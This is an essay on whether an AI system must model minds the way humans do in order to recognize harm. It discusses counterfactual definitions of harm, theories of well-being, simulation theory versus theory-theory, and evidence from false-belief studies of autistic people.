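# Does reliably recognizing harm to humans require an AI to model minds like a human's?

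## What it means to recognize harm, and to model a mind like a human's

Harm recognition is the ability to tell correctly that something is making a person worse off, or would do so. People do this all day, often without much thought. A host notices that a joke has hurt a guest, and a nurse notices that a patient who says he is fine is in pain. According to an old idea in philosophy and psychology, people recognize what hurts others partly by drawing on what has hurt them. An artificial intelligence (AI) system has no body that feels pain and no childhood memories of being embarrassed, so it may lack this guide, yet people already ask AI systems about their illnesses and marriages. Whether such a system can recognize harm reliably without a mind that works like a human's depends a good deal on what one means by "harm", "reliably" and "like a human's".

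### Harm as a comparison

Under the most widely accepted definition of harm, an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The event doesn't have to be something a person did, so a flood can harm someone just as a theft can.

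Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula:

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

*a* is the action somebody took, *x* the circumstances and *y* the outcome that followed. *U* measures how well off the affected person is. The barred *a* is the default action, the baseline for comparison, which is often "do nothing", and *y\** ranges over the outcomes that the default might have produced for the same person. (An integral replaces the sum when outcomes vary continuously.) The formula averages how much better off the person would have been under the default, counting zero for outcomes in which they would have been no better off and weighting each outcome by its probability given what did happen. Without the zeros, an action's benefits to some people could cancel out its harm to others.

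Their example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, so the survival rates give no reason to prefer one. The harm calculation scores survival as 1 and death as 0, and takes no treatment as the default. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Treatment 2 also saves more of the patients who would otherwise have died (0.4 against 0.3), so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, and the survival rates reflect only this net figure.

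Telling whether someone was harmed requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, not just the outcome. If one patient dies after treatment 1 and another dies after treatment 2, the outcome is the same, but the doctor may have harmed only one of them.

Applying the formula also requires a default action, which the formula does not supply. Suppose Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have loved. If the clubs are hers and the default is that she keeps them, she has not harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for them, the default is that she hands them over, so she has harmed him by withholding them. Richens and colleagues regard this freedom to choose the default as a strength of the account, and they are probably right, but it means that an observer has to know what people owe and expect of one another before applying the formula.

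Philosophers have raised several objections to the counterfactual account. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him, Bob is no poorer than he would otherwise have been, yet Alice has surely harmed him. The repair is to hold Eve's behaviour fixed and count only the direct effect of Alice's. Wingårdh (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, arguing that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. The formula depends on there being an answer, because its causal model gives every "what if" a definite result once all the background facts are in place. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, instead defends a comparison with how the person was faring before, and other philosophers count being badly off as harm whatever the comparison. But the counterfactual account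 remains dominant, and it is precise enough to work with.

### What counts as worse off

The formula does not define *U*. Philosophers usually define it in one of three ways, which the *Well-Being* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. On this view, harm is whatever worsens that balance, so an event that never affects a person's experience cannot harm her. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you, for the rest of your life, experiences such as writing a great novel, without your knowing that you were plugged in. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had. Hedonists can reply that this reluctance is a habit of thought that hedonism itself can justify, and the Stanford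 Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as unsettled.

Desire theorists take the refusal at face value. They hold that a person is harmed when she doesn't get what she wants, even if she never finds out. But people sometimes want things that are terrible for them. For example, a boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub might hold a gun to his own head and, at that moment, want to pull the trigger. More careful versions of the theory therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires a person would have with full information. These versions handle the boy's case better, but they make harm harder to recognize, because an observer must now estimate what a person would want if she knew more.

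The third family, objective list theories, holds that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy them, and that losing them is a harm. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, describes a case that lends some support to this view. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant, and a custodian meets all his remaining wishes. Nagel thinks the man has still suffered a severe misfortune, and most people would agree. Critics usually call such lists élitist, because they seem to let a theorist tell people what is good for them.

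The counterfactual account is attractive partly because it seems to work with any of these. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is only apparent, and that the golf-club and double-robbery puzzles arise because people's verdicts already depend on unstated views about well-being. Four cases show how much the choice between views of well-being matters.

| Case | Felt experience | Satisfied preferences | Objective goods |
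|---|---|---|---|
| A broken arm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Surgery the patient wants | Benefit, if it spares more pain than it causes | Benefit, if she understands what she is choosing | Benefit, if it restores health |
| A diary read in secret, never discovered | No harm | Harm, if she wanted it private | Harm, if privacy is on the list |
| A gift that humiliates | Harm, if the shame outweighs the pleasure | Harm, if she would rather have gone without | Harm, if the loss of dignity outweighs the gift |

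The broken arm is easy. All three theories agree, and the harm is there on the X-ray.

Surgery is a hard case for recognizing harm because an incision resembles an assault. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) discusses five objections, one of which concerns how someone can harm a person while benefiting her. Part of the explanation is that the cut is bad but the operation is good on balance. The patient's consent may explain the rest. Rabenberg's *Harm* describes Seana Shiffrin's view that a harm is a condition that clashes badly with a person's will. On this view, the same operation could harm a patient who had refused it but not one who had asked for it, even though no scan of their bodies would tell them apart.

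Reading someone's diary without her knowledge leaves her mood and health unchanged, so there is nothing for an observer to see. Munch uses it as a stock example of lost privacy, because someone now knows more about the diarist. Nagel's point about betrayal is a good reply to the hedonist, who has to say that what she doesn't know can't hurt her. He argues that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed, and that it would be odd if betrayal were bad only because discovering it makes them unhappy. If that is right, an observer could watch the diarist for years and miss the harm unless he knew that she wanted the diary kept private. If she had left it out for her sister to read, her sister's reading it would not have harmed her.

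The gift is the most complicated of the four, since the recipient seems better off. Mary Douglas, an anthropologist who had worked for a charitable foundation, wrote in her foreword to Mauss's *The Gift* that people praise charity although "we know that it wounds". Some experimental evidence supports her. In three experiments, *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (2025) found that children given help they had not asked for felt less competent and liked the task less than children left alone, and many of those helped denied it. Another study, *When Is Humiliation More Intense?*, found that help after a humiliating incident did not reduce the humiliation people reported, possibly because help can look like a display of dominance. Neither study is about presents, but presents can hurt for the same reason, because of what the recipient believes the giver thinks of her.

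Some harms are visible on the body, while others depend on what the victim believes, wants or has agreed to. Recognizing the second kind seems to require what psychologists call mindreading, or theory of mind, which means working out what someone believes, wants, intends or feels.

### Recognizing, blaming and caring

Recognizing harm is different from judging whoever caused it. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the treatment, the treatment harmed the patient, but the doctor may deserve no blame. In an example from Richens and colleagues, by contrast, a passer-by with no duty of care walks past a patient who then dies. Compared with the default of not treating, the passer-by caused zero harm, though his conduct may still be reprehensible. Blame depends largely on what the harmer knew and intended, whereas the harms in the diary and gift examples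 depend on the victim's mind. An experiment in which people judge how much punishment someone deserves may therefore reveal little about whether they can recognize harm.

Caring about harm is different from recognizing it. Affective empathy means responding to another person's feeling with a fitting feeling of one's own, as when a friend's grief makes you sad for her. Concern means being motivated to prevent or relieve another person's harm. The entry on *Empathy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the two often occur together but can also occur separately. Sharing someone's distress can overwhelm an observer so much that he attends only to his own discomfort. And detached recognition that somebody is suffering might be enough to produce concern without any shared feeling. But recognition doesn't guarantee concern, since a torturer also needs to be good at recognizing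 harm.

### Like a human's in what respect?

When people say that an AI should model human minds "the way we do", they can mean at least three things.

People who say an AI should recognize harm as humans do may mean that it should call the same things harmful, or that it should also reach those verdicts by the same process. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that much of the dispute over whether AI systems have theory of mind comes from confusing these two meanings. In one of their examples, a machine that looks up every product in a stored table gives the same answers as a person who multiplies the numbers, but it has not learned the person's method. Their other example is the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks into a mirror and, if it recognizes itself, reaches for its own forehead.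 An engineer could build a robot that passes with a single rule, "if you see a red dot, raise your arm to your forehead". Its passing would not show that it recognizes itself, or that children pass by following the same rule.

Concepts, the categories a system uses to describe a situation, lie between its verdicts and the process that produces them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who is standing in a bike lane, waiting to cross the road. She doesn't know the bike lane is there, but an observer who assumes she sees the street as he does may infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her. To infer her wishes correctly, he has to work out which concepts she is using, but he doesn't have to share her ignorance or reason through the same steps as another pedestrian would. Two systems could have the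 same concepts and process them quite differently.

An alien model predicts people well using concepts or processes unlike human ones. It might still agree with people about nearly everything, and it might even judge harm more accurately, because people are sometimes wrong about harm. The children's helpers, for example, presumably meant well. Agreement with people is a convenient test of accuracy, and often the only one available, but it is not the same as accuracy.

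### What "reliably" demands, and the argument under test

A system that reliably recognizes harm misses few real harms and raises few false alarms. It is easy to do one of these while failing at the other. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 conversations involve a harm, and a system flags all 5 but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 20 false alarms for every 5 true ones, and its users will learn to ignore it.

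Reliability also means staying accurate in unfamiliar cases. Richens and colleagues consider objectives that depend only on actions, circumstances and actual outcomes, and not on what would have happened otherwise. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any such objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that makes the best policy by that objective do needless harm, even if the system retrains in the new conditions. An assistant that manages someone's health could look safe for years on feedback from patients and clinicians and still be open to this failure. The theorem concerns choosing actions more than spotting harms, and it calls for causal reasoning, which may or may not include a model of anyone's mind. A good model of the disease was enough to separate treatment 1 from treatment 2, but it would not be enough for the diary case.

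The case for giving AI a human-like mind, or at least a human-like way of reading minds, starts from examples like the diary. It has four steps:

1. Identifying some harms requires mindreading.
2. Humans read minds by using their own.
3. No other method is reliable enough.
4. So an AI that is to recognize harm reliably needs a human-like process.

The diary and gift examples support the claim that recognizing some harms requires mindreading, but a system could instead learn the rule that reading other people's diaries is harmful, without thinking about diarists at all. That rule would usually work, but it would wrongly identify harm when a diarist wanted her sister to read her diary. The claim is therefore strongest for unusual cases. Besides more examples like these, the relevant evidence is whether observers who are poor at mindreading miss the harms they should miss if the claim is true.

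The psychological claim that people understand other minds by using their own has a long history. Theodor Lipps, who made empathy a central idea in the study of other minds, thought that people recognize anger in a face by inwardly imitating it. An older account says that people reason by analogy: I behave like that when I am in pain, she is behaving like that, so she is in pain. Both accounts assume that the observer and the observed are alike, which is in doubt when the observer is an AI. The modern dispute is between simulation theory, which says that people run their own mental processes on another person's situation, and theory-theory, which says that they apply general knowledge of how minds work. Relevant evidence comes from experiments on the mistakes people make and from recordings of mirroring, which is activity in an observer's brain that resembles the activity of doing or feeling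 the same thing oneself. Another test is to study people who have never had the feeling they are judging, such as those born unable to feel pain, who cannot draw on memories of it.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is also the easiest to refute, since a single reliable recognizer that works some other way would be enough. A failed one would prove much less, because a different design might succeed. Unusual human minds are useful tests, though each lacks or alters only one or two ingredients of a human mind. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from enormous quantities of text, differ from human minds far more. But people wrote most of that text, and a model may have stored their verdicts roughly as the lookup table stores the answers to multiplication problems, so its performance on unfamiliar cases is better evidence than its performance on familiar ones.

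The conclusion is about the process an AI uses to model minds. A weaker version of the argument, on which reliable mindreading needs human concepts but could use them in any number of ways, would place a weaker demand on AI. Attempts to train AI systems towards human concepts or human empathy bear on which demand is right, provided that somebody checks whether the systems then recognize more harms. Neither demand requires an AI to care about people. An AI could fully meet either one and still be very good at hurting people, so research on psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness towards others, bears less on whether the conclusion is true than on how much safer meeting the demand would make an AI.

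## Simulation and theory: two accounts of how people understand minds

The case for a human-like AI assumes that people read other minds by using their own, which philosophers and psychologists dispute. David Hume and Adam Smith both had versions of the idea, but the modern dispute began in 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal published papers defending what became simulation theory against theory-theory, then the standard view. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, joined them in 1989 and later wrote the fullest defence of simulation.

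Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, compare the two accounts to two ways of predicting how a new aeroplane will behave at a certain speed. An engineer can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can put a model of the plane in a wind tunnel and watch. Theory-theorists think people predict each other by something like the calculation, while simulation theorists think they do it by something like the wind tunnel test, using their own minds as the model.

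### Using your own mind as the model

A short story in *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) has become the usual example. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport to catch different flights that are due to leave at the same time. A traffic jam delays them, and they arrive 30 minutes after the scheduled departure time. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. Of the students asked who would be more upset, 96% said Mr Tees.

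According to simulation theory, a student reaches that answer roughly as follows.

1. She takes on Mr Tees's situation in imagination: the traffic jam, the late arrival, the news about the plane.
2. She sets aside whatever in her own mind doesn't belong to him, such as her knowledge that she has no plane to catch.
3. She lets her own emotional processes respond to the imagined situation, and they produce a faint version of his frustration.
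4. She recognizes this as frustration and attributes it to Mr Tees.

She then does the same for Mr Crane, feels less upset, and answers "Mr Tees". If she had been asked what Mr Tees would do next, she would have used her own decision-making instead of her emotions, reached a pretend decision, and attributed it to him without acting on it. Simulation theorists call this running a process "off-line". She doesn't need to know that near misses upset people more than wide ones.

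Goldman thought that a simulation could be accurate without any such knowledge if the process in the observer is the same as the process in the other person, or relevantly similar, and starts from the same or relevantly similar states (quoted in Davies 1994, *The Mental Simulation Debate*). We can usually assume that the processes are similar enough between two people, but not between a person and a machine.

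The story matters for harm recognition because the two men's situations are nearly identical. Both expected to miss their planes, and both did. Kahneman and Tversky think Mr Tees is more upset only because it is easier for him to imagine saving five minutes than for Mr Crane to imagine saving half an hour. An observer who knew all the departure times but nothing about people would have no reason to think Mr Tees was worse off.

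The 96% is weak evidence for simulation theory, though. Kahneman and Tversky used "simulation" more broadly, to mean running a mental model of any situation. One of their examples is a civil war in Saudi Arabia, which people can predict without reproducing it in themselves, as simulation theory says they do with another person's mental states. In their explanation of the airport story, the two travellers are the ones who simulate, by imagining how close they came to catching their planes. The students need only know what Kahneman and Tversky call the standard emotional script for missing a flight, which is a piece of general knowledge. Because the question went to students rather than stranded passengers, the figure also measures how far people agree about Mr Tees, not whether they are right.

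Vivid imagining is compatible with either theory, although many people will object that they *noticed* themselves imagining the airport. Stich and Nichols answer this objection well with the example of someone asked how many windows her house has. She will probably imagine walking from room to room and counting them, but she can only get the answer right by using information she has stored about the house.

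Simulation theorists also disagree about what the student does. The four steps above follow Goldman, who thinks that she must look inward, identify her own state and then project it. An old objection to such accounts is that she would learn only how *she* would feel at the airport. De Bruin (2010), in *Mind in practice*, traces this objection to the philosopher Max Scheler. Gordon's version avoids it. He borrowed the example of Mr Tees to argue that the student can imagine being Mr Tees, as an actor becomes a character, and not just imagine herself in his place. She then doesn't need to examine her own feelings. To find out what Mr Tees believes about the plane, she asks, from his position, whether it has gone. But if Mr Tees had been dreading the trip, she would have to know that before she could become him, and it is hard to see how she could learn it through imagination alone.

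Heal's version is more modest. She calls the process "co-cognition", which means thinking about the same subject matter as the other person, and she restricts it to reasoning. If you want sushi and believe you can get it by phoning a certain restaurant, I can work out that you will phone by reasoning from the same desire and belief. If you have taken a drug, I can't work out its effects on you this way, and I need to know something about the drug. The pain of a broken arm seems to be like the drug's effects in this respect. The shame of a humiliating gift follows from what the recipient believes about the giver, so it seems an observer could work it out by reasoning, at least in part. If Heal is right, an observer's own mind is most useful for recognizing some of the harms that are hardest to see.

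### Knowing how minds work

Theory-theorists hold that people use something like a body of laws to understand minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example that someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide to take that action. In the airport case, the law might be that people mind a loss more when they came close to avoiding it.

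Goldman objected that philosophers who try to write these laws down do it badly, which would be odd if everyone used them constantly, and that small children could hardly have learned them. The usual reply is that the same is true of grammar. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule, and linguists still have no complete set of rules for any language. Yet nobody thinks people judge grammar by simulation. They use tacit knowledge, which is knowledge they can't report.

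Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, developmental psychologists, argue that children build a theory of mind much as scientists build theories, by gathering evidence and revising their ideas. Alan Leslie, another psychologist, thinks the core of a theory of mind is innate. On this view, a part of the mind specialized for representing mental states matures in early childhood and allows the child to represent a representation. For example, the thought "Maxi believes that the chocolate is in the box" can be true even if the chocolate is somewhere else, and a child who could think only about chocolate and boxes could not have it.

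In an experiment by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, a puppet named Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to the cupboard. Five-year-olds say Maxi will look for it in the box, but children between three and four say he will look in the cupboard. Gopnik and Wellman argue that the older children have replaced their first theory of mind with a better one, in which beliefs can be false. Simulation theorists reply that the younger children have not yet learned to set aside their own knowledge.

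Both explanations work, up to a point. But the younger children do understand that Maxi wants his chocolate, although they have no wish for it themselves. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, reports that even two-year-olds reason accurately about desires that differ from their own, while differing beliefs defeat children for at least another year. Since a small child has had both beliefs and desires all along, a simulation theorist has to explain why she can set aside one and not the other. A theory-theorist can say that belief is the harder concept, which seems the better explanation.*​*

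Davies nevertheless judged the evidence from children inconclusive as a whole, and later experiments with infants have not settled the matter. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor who had not seen a toy move. The infants looked longer when she reached for the toy's new location, as if they had expected her to reach for the old location. Defenders of the innate view can take this as a sign that children have the concept of belief very early. Goldman and a colleague replied that the infants may only be imagining the scene as the actor saw it, without judging anything about her beliefs.

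### From a wince to an injury

The modern computational version of theory-theory treats mindreading as a calculation with probabilities. An observer starts with an estimate of a person's mental state, sees her act, and revises the estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose a man has fallen off his bicycle. Before looking at him closely, a passer-by puts the chance that he is injured at 0.2. She thinks that an injured man would wince with probability 0.9 and an uninjured one with probability 0.1. Then he winces:

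$$P(\text{injured}\mid\text{wince})=\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2+0.1\times 0.8}=\frac{0.18}{0.26}\approx 0.69$$

His wince raises the chance of injury from one in five to more than two in three. If he hadn't winced, the chance would have fallen to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03.

The calculation is accurate only if its inputs are. Suppose the cyclist is stoical and would wince at an injury only 30% of the time. If he doesn't wince, the probability that he is injured is now 0.14/0.86, or about 0.16. An observer who assumed he was like everyone else would calculate 0.03 and walk on. Her arithmetic would be correct, but she would be making the same mistake as a nurse who takes a patient's word that he is fine.

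The passer-by may have based the likelihoods, 0.9 and 0.1, on seeing many people fall off bicycles or on hearing what injured people do, as a theory-theorist would expect. But she may also have imagined falling off a bicycle and noticed that she would wince. In that case she got the likelihoods by simulation, and used Bayes' rule only to draw a conclusion from them.

A table of probabilities can cover simple habits like wincing, but there are too many deliberate actions to list. Cognitive scientists therefore often put a planner inside the model, a procedure that computes what a reasonably sensible person with a given set of beliefs and desires would do. In this method, known as inverse planning, the model tries out different beliefs and desires and favours those that would have made the observed action likely.

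Simulation theorists had described a similar procedure without the mathematics. Stich and Nichols discuss a stranger who addresses you in a foreign language in a restaurant. You might suppose that he thinks you speak only that language and wants to ask you something, or that he wants to impress you or make you laugh. Each of these, fed into your own decision-making, would lead you to do what he did, so you choose the most plausible one for him. Gordon thought that when nothing else decides between explanations, people follow a "principle of least pretending" and prefer the one that departs least from their own view of the world. In Bayesian terms, this is a prior that favours minds like one's own.

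Under the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, whether the planner is a simulation depends on whether the observer reuses the mechanism that makes her own decisions. A chess program that predicts your next move by running its own move-choosing routine from your side of the board is simulating you. If it instead uses a separate model of how people play, built from records of their games, it is using a theory. The equations could look the same in both cases, but the simulating program will make a characteristic mistake with beginners, predicting the brilliant move that it would play itself.

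### What people's mistakes show

Weaknesses like this one offer a way to test the two theories. Saxe begins with an example from physics. An inner tube flies straight when it leaves a spiral waterslide, but many people asked where it will land draw a path that keeps curving. People who tested the question with a scale model might mark the landing point a little wrong, but their errors would scatter around the right answer. Errors that all go one way suggest that people are relying on a false theory. If people's errors about minds also all go one way, they are probably not just running a model of the mind and reading off the result.

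Stich and Nichols had already made an argument of this sort. In one experiment they describe, people who had been given a lottery ticket sold it back for an average of $1.96, while people who had picked their own asked for an average of $8.67. Almost none of the undergraduates whom Stich asked to imagine both situations predicted this difference, even though each had a human decision-making system to consult. The usual defence is that the students gave that system the wrong inputs, because imagining that you picked a ticket may not affect you the way picking one does.

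That defence seems reasonable for the lottery, so Saxe looks for errors it can't explain. One comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult see two dishes, a round one that holds red and green beads and a square one that holds only yellow beads. Someone then moves a bead from the round dish into a bag, keeping it hidden from view. The child knows the bead is green, but the adult doesn't. Asked what colour the adult thinks it is, four-year-olds overwhelmingly answer red.

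A child who simulated the adult successfully would say that the adult doesn't know, while one whose own knowledge interfered with the simulation would say "green". The answer "red" makes sense only if the child is applying a rule that people who don't know something get it wrong. The children apply this rule quite carefully, since none of them said "yellow".

Adults make comparable errors about their spouses. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked both members of married couples how often they were responsible for various good and bad events in the marriage, and how the other would answer. People took credit for the good events and blame for the bad ones about equally, but they predicted that their spouses would claim more of the good and less of the bad. If they had used their own minds as a guide, they would have expected their spouses to be as even-handed as they were. They seem instead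 to have relied on a common belief that other people are self-serving. Undergraduates who had never met the couples predicted even more bias.

Simulation theorists answer that many errors do look like the person's own knowledge leaking into the simulation. People who know something tend to assume that others know it too, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. This is what we would expect if people model others with their own minds and don't fully set aside their own perspective. Saxe accepts this explanation of the curse of knowledge, but argues that "wrong inputs" doesn't explain the beads or the marriages unless someone can say why the inputs were wrong in that particular way. She thinks the obvious explanation is that a theory supplied those inputs.

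Nichols and Stich later softened their position and suggested that people simulate where they are accurate and theorize where they are not. Saxe disagrees, and she is surely right that a theory can be accurate most of the time, since people would be unlikely to keep one that wasn't. The errors show fairly convincingly that people have and use general beliefs about minds, but they don't rule out that people sometimes simulate too.

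### Whether the two theories are really different

Some philosophers have suspected that the two accounts do not really differ. Daniel Dennett pointed out in 1987 that when someone pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what she imagines depends on what she knows about physics. He asked why pretending to be another person should be any different. If it isn't, simulating a person is a way of applying a theory about people.

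Heal and Goldman replied that people resemble each other, though they don't resemble bridges. I can find out what you would conclude from your beliefs by reasoning from them myself, without a theory of how that reasoning works. Frank Jackson answered that this relies on the assumption that you resemble me, which is itself a small theory. But a method can depend on a fact that its user doesn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of salt, which dissolves because of its molecular structure without any knowledge of chemistry.

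Davies describes a subtler way in which the distinction between simulation and theory might collapse. If each step between statements in a psychological theory has a corresponding causal step in the simulator's mind, then on some accounts of tacit knowledge she tacitly knows the theory. Davies separates the two by what she is thinking about. If she reasons from "Mr Tees believes that the plane has gone", she is thinking about a belief, and her reasoning may well embody a theory of beliefs. If she takes up his point of view and thinks "the plane has gone", she is thinking about a plane. This distinction is real, but it concerns what goes on inside the observer, and both processes could lead to the same verdict about Mr Tees.

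Most of those in the debate now accept some mixture of simulation and theory. Goldman's 2006 version divides mindreading into two levels. Low-level mindreading is fast, automatic and mostly unconscious, as when someone sees disgust in a face. He thinks it works by mirroring, and cites mirror neurons in support. High-level mindreading uses imagination to work out beliefs, desires and decisions, as in the four steps of the airport example. General knowledge can help set up the simulation or replace it where it fails.

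Evidence from Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disease, gives some support to this mixture of the two accounts. People with the disease often have difficulty feeling disgust and recognizing it in faces, although they can still see faces properly and know what disgust is. But the philosopher Luca Barlassina noted that they recognize disgust normally from visual clues other than faces. The disease seems to damage one way of recognizing disgust and leave another intact. However, it affects much of the brain, and disgust is only one emotion, so the same may not be true of every emotion.

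Researchers do not yet know how much each process contributes in ordinary life. Goldman, a simulation theorist, claimed only that people "often" simulate, and thought it unreasonable to ask for more precision.

### What to expect of a mind built differently

The two theories' predictions differ more clearly when the observer is unlike the person she observes. If people understand others mainly by simulation, an observer who lacks some human feeling should have trouble with that feeling in particular, because she would expect others to react as she does. Someone who could not be humiliated would see the humiliating gift as an ordinary one. An AI that used its own processes as the model would fail more widely, much as the chess program fails with beginners, because neither of Goldman's conditions would hold. On Heal's version, an AI that reasoned as people do could still follow their reasoning,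 but it would have to learn separately how pain or a drug affects them.

On the learned version of theory-theory, an observer's own feelings matter much less than her evidence. She could understand humiliation without ever having felt it if she had learned enough about what humiliates people. She would mostly make mistakes where her information was poor or misleading, so she would have trouble judging how the stoical cyclist felt whether or not she had ever been hurt herself. If the core of the theory is innate, her understanding of others would depend largely on whether she had that core or could acquire an equivalent. A person who had every ordinary feeling but lacked the core should have trouble understanding false beliefs but still recognize easily that a broken arm hurts.

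None of these views implies that an observer with an alien mind must fail to understand people. When Heal and Goldman defended simulation against Dennett, they accepted that a system has to use a theory to predict another that is radically different from it. They were thinking of people predicting how bridges behave, but the same would be true of a machine predicting people. So even if simulation theory were entirely correct, it would still be an open question whether a machine could reliably recognize what harms people by using a theory of them learned from outside.

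## How autistic people judge harm

Autism is a lifelong developmental condition. Autistic people communicate and socialize differently from most others, and they often have intense interests and prefer routine. Autism became part of the dispute between simulation theory and theory-theory in 1985, when three London psychologists proposed that autistic children have trouble working out what other people believe. If they were right, studying autistic people could show which other abilities depend on mindreading, possibly including harm recognition. Many researchers now think the proposal was too sweeping, but it led to useful experiments on how people judge harm.

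### The false-belief task

In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith adapted the puppet play about Maxi and his chocolate. In their version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child has to point to where Sally will look for the marble.

Of 27 typically developing preschool children, 23 correctly pointed to the basket, and so did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of 20 autistic children did, and the other 16 pointed to where the marble really was. They remembered where Sally had put it, and their mental ages were higher than those of the children with Down's syndrome, so neither poor memory nor low general ability seemed to explain the result.

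The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control task that helps test whether autistic children found the false-belief task hard for some reason other than having to think about a mind. Debbie Zaitchik introduced it in 1990, and autism researchers soon took it up. Sally photographs the ball in its original place, someone moves the ball, and the child has to say where it will be in the picture. Like Sally's belief, the photograph is out of date, but the child doesn't have to think about a mind to answer. Autistic children generally did well with the photograph, even when they failed the belief task.

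Each side in the philosophical dispute could explain this. Leslie thought that autism affects the innate mechanism that lets a child represent a representation. He thought this also explained why autistic children tend to play fewer games of make-believe, since a child who pretends that a banana is a telephone must keep the pretence separate from what she knows about bananas. Simulation theorists instead treated make-believe as the more basic ability, since a child who doesn't readily pretend will find it hard to imagine herself in Sally's position. Those who think children learn a theory of mind from evidence could say that autistic children pay attention to different things and so learn a different theory.

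### Challenges to the original claim

Many autistic people pass false-belief tasks, especially as adults. In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) gave autistic and non-autistic adults short stories about false beliefs and out-of-date photographs, with ten seconds to read each one. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate. Across both groups, participants answered 93% of the belief questions and 86% of the photograph questions correctly.

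Some psychologists think autistic adults pass false-belief tests by using strategies they worked out themselves. As evidence, Moran and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which autistic adults answered correctly but did not look in advance towards the place where a mistaken person would search. That evidence is now weaker because other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the anticipatory looks even in non-autistic adults.

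In 2019, the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher and the rhetoric scholar Remi Yergeau argued that the evidence does not support the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. According to their review, several of the best-known findings did not replicate, and different tests of theory of mind often did not agree with one another or predict how people get on socially. They also pointed out that a child needs fairly advanced grammar to follow a test question about what a character thinks. These are serious problems with treating a score on such a test as a measure of a single ability, but they do not show that autistic and non-autistic people understand other people's minds in the same way.

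In 2012, Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the failure is mutual, because each has trouble understanding someone who experiences the world differently. He called this the double empathy problem. Researchers had mostly measured only one side of it. In 2016, Rosanna Edey and colleagues had autistic and non-autistic adults move triangles to convey mental states. Non-autistic viewers interpreted the animations better when other non-autistic people had made them.

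Another test of Milton's idea has had inconsistent results. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along chains of eight. All-autistic chains kept as many details as all-non-autistic chains, while chains that alternated between the two groups lost more. But in a larger study of 311 people, published by Crompton's group in 2025, the mixed chains did about as well as the others. So autistic people pass information to each other well, but it is less clear that they pass it to each other better than to non-autistic people.

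Retelling a story is also very different from noticing that somebody is hurt. Still, if Milton is right, non-autistic people may miss harms to autistic people. The experiments on harm are poorly suited to detecting this, because they use the non-autistic group's answers as the baseline.

### Wrongs with victims and broken rules

By the age of three, most children think hitting someone is worse than wearing pyjamas to school. They also think hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas wearing pyjamas would then be fine. Psychologists call wrongs like hitting moral and wrongs like wearing pyjamas conventional. A moral wrong in this sense has a victim, so telling the two apart requires some grasp of harm.

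James Blair reported in 1996 that autistic children draw this distinction too, including those who fail false-belief tasks. *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) cites three later studies that support his finding. These findings count against any view that recognizing harm always depends on reasoning about beliefs.

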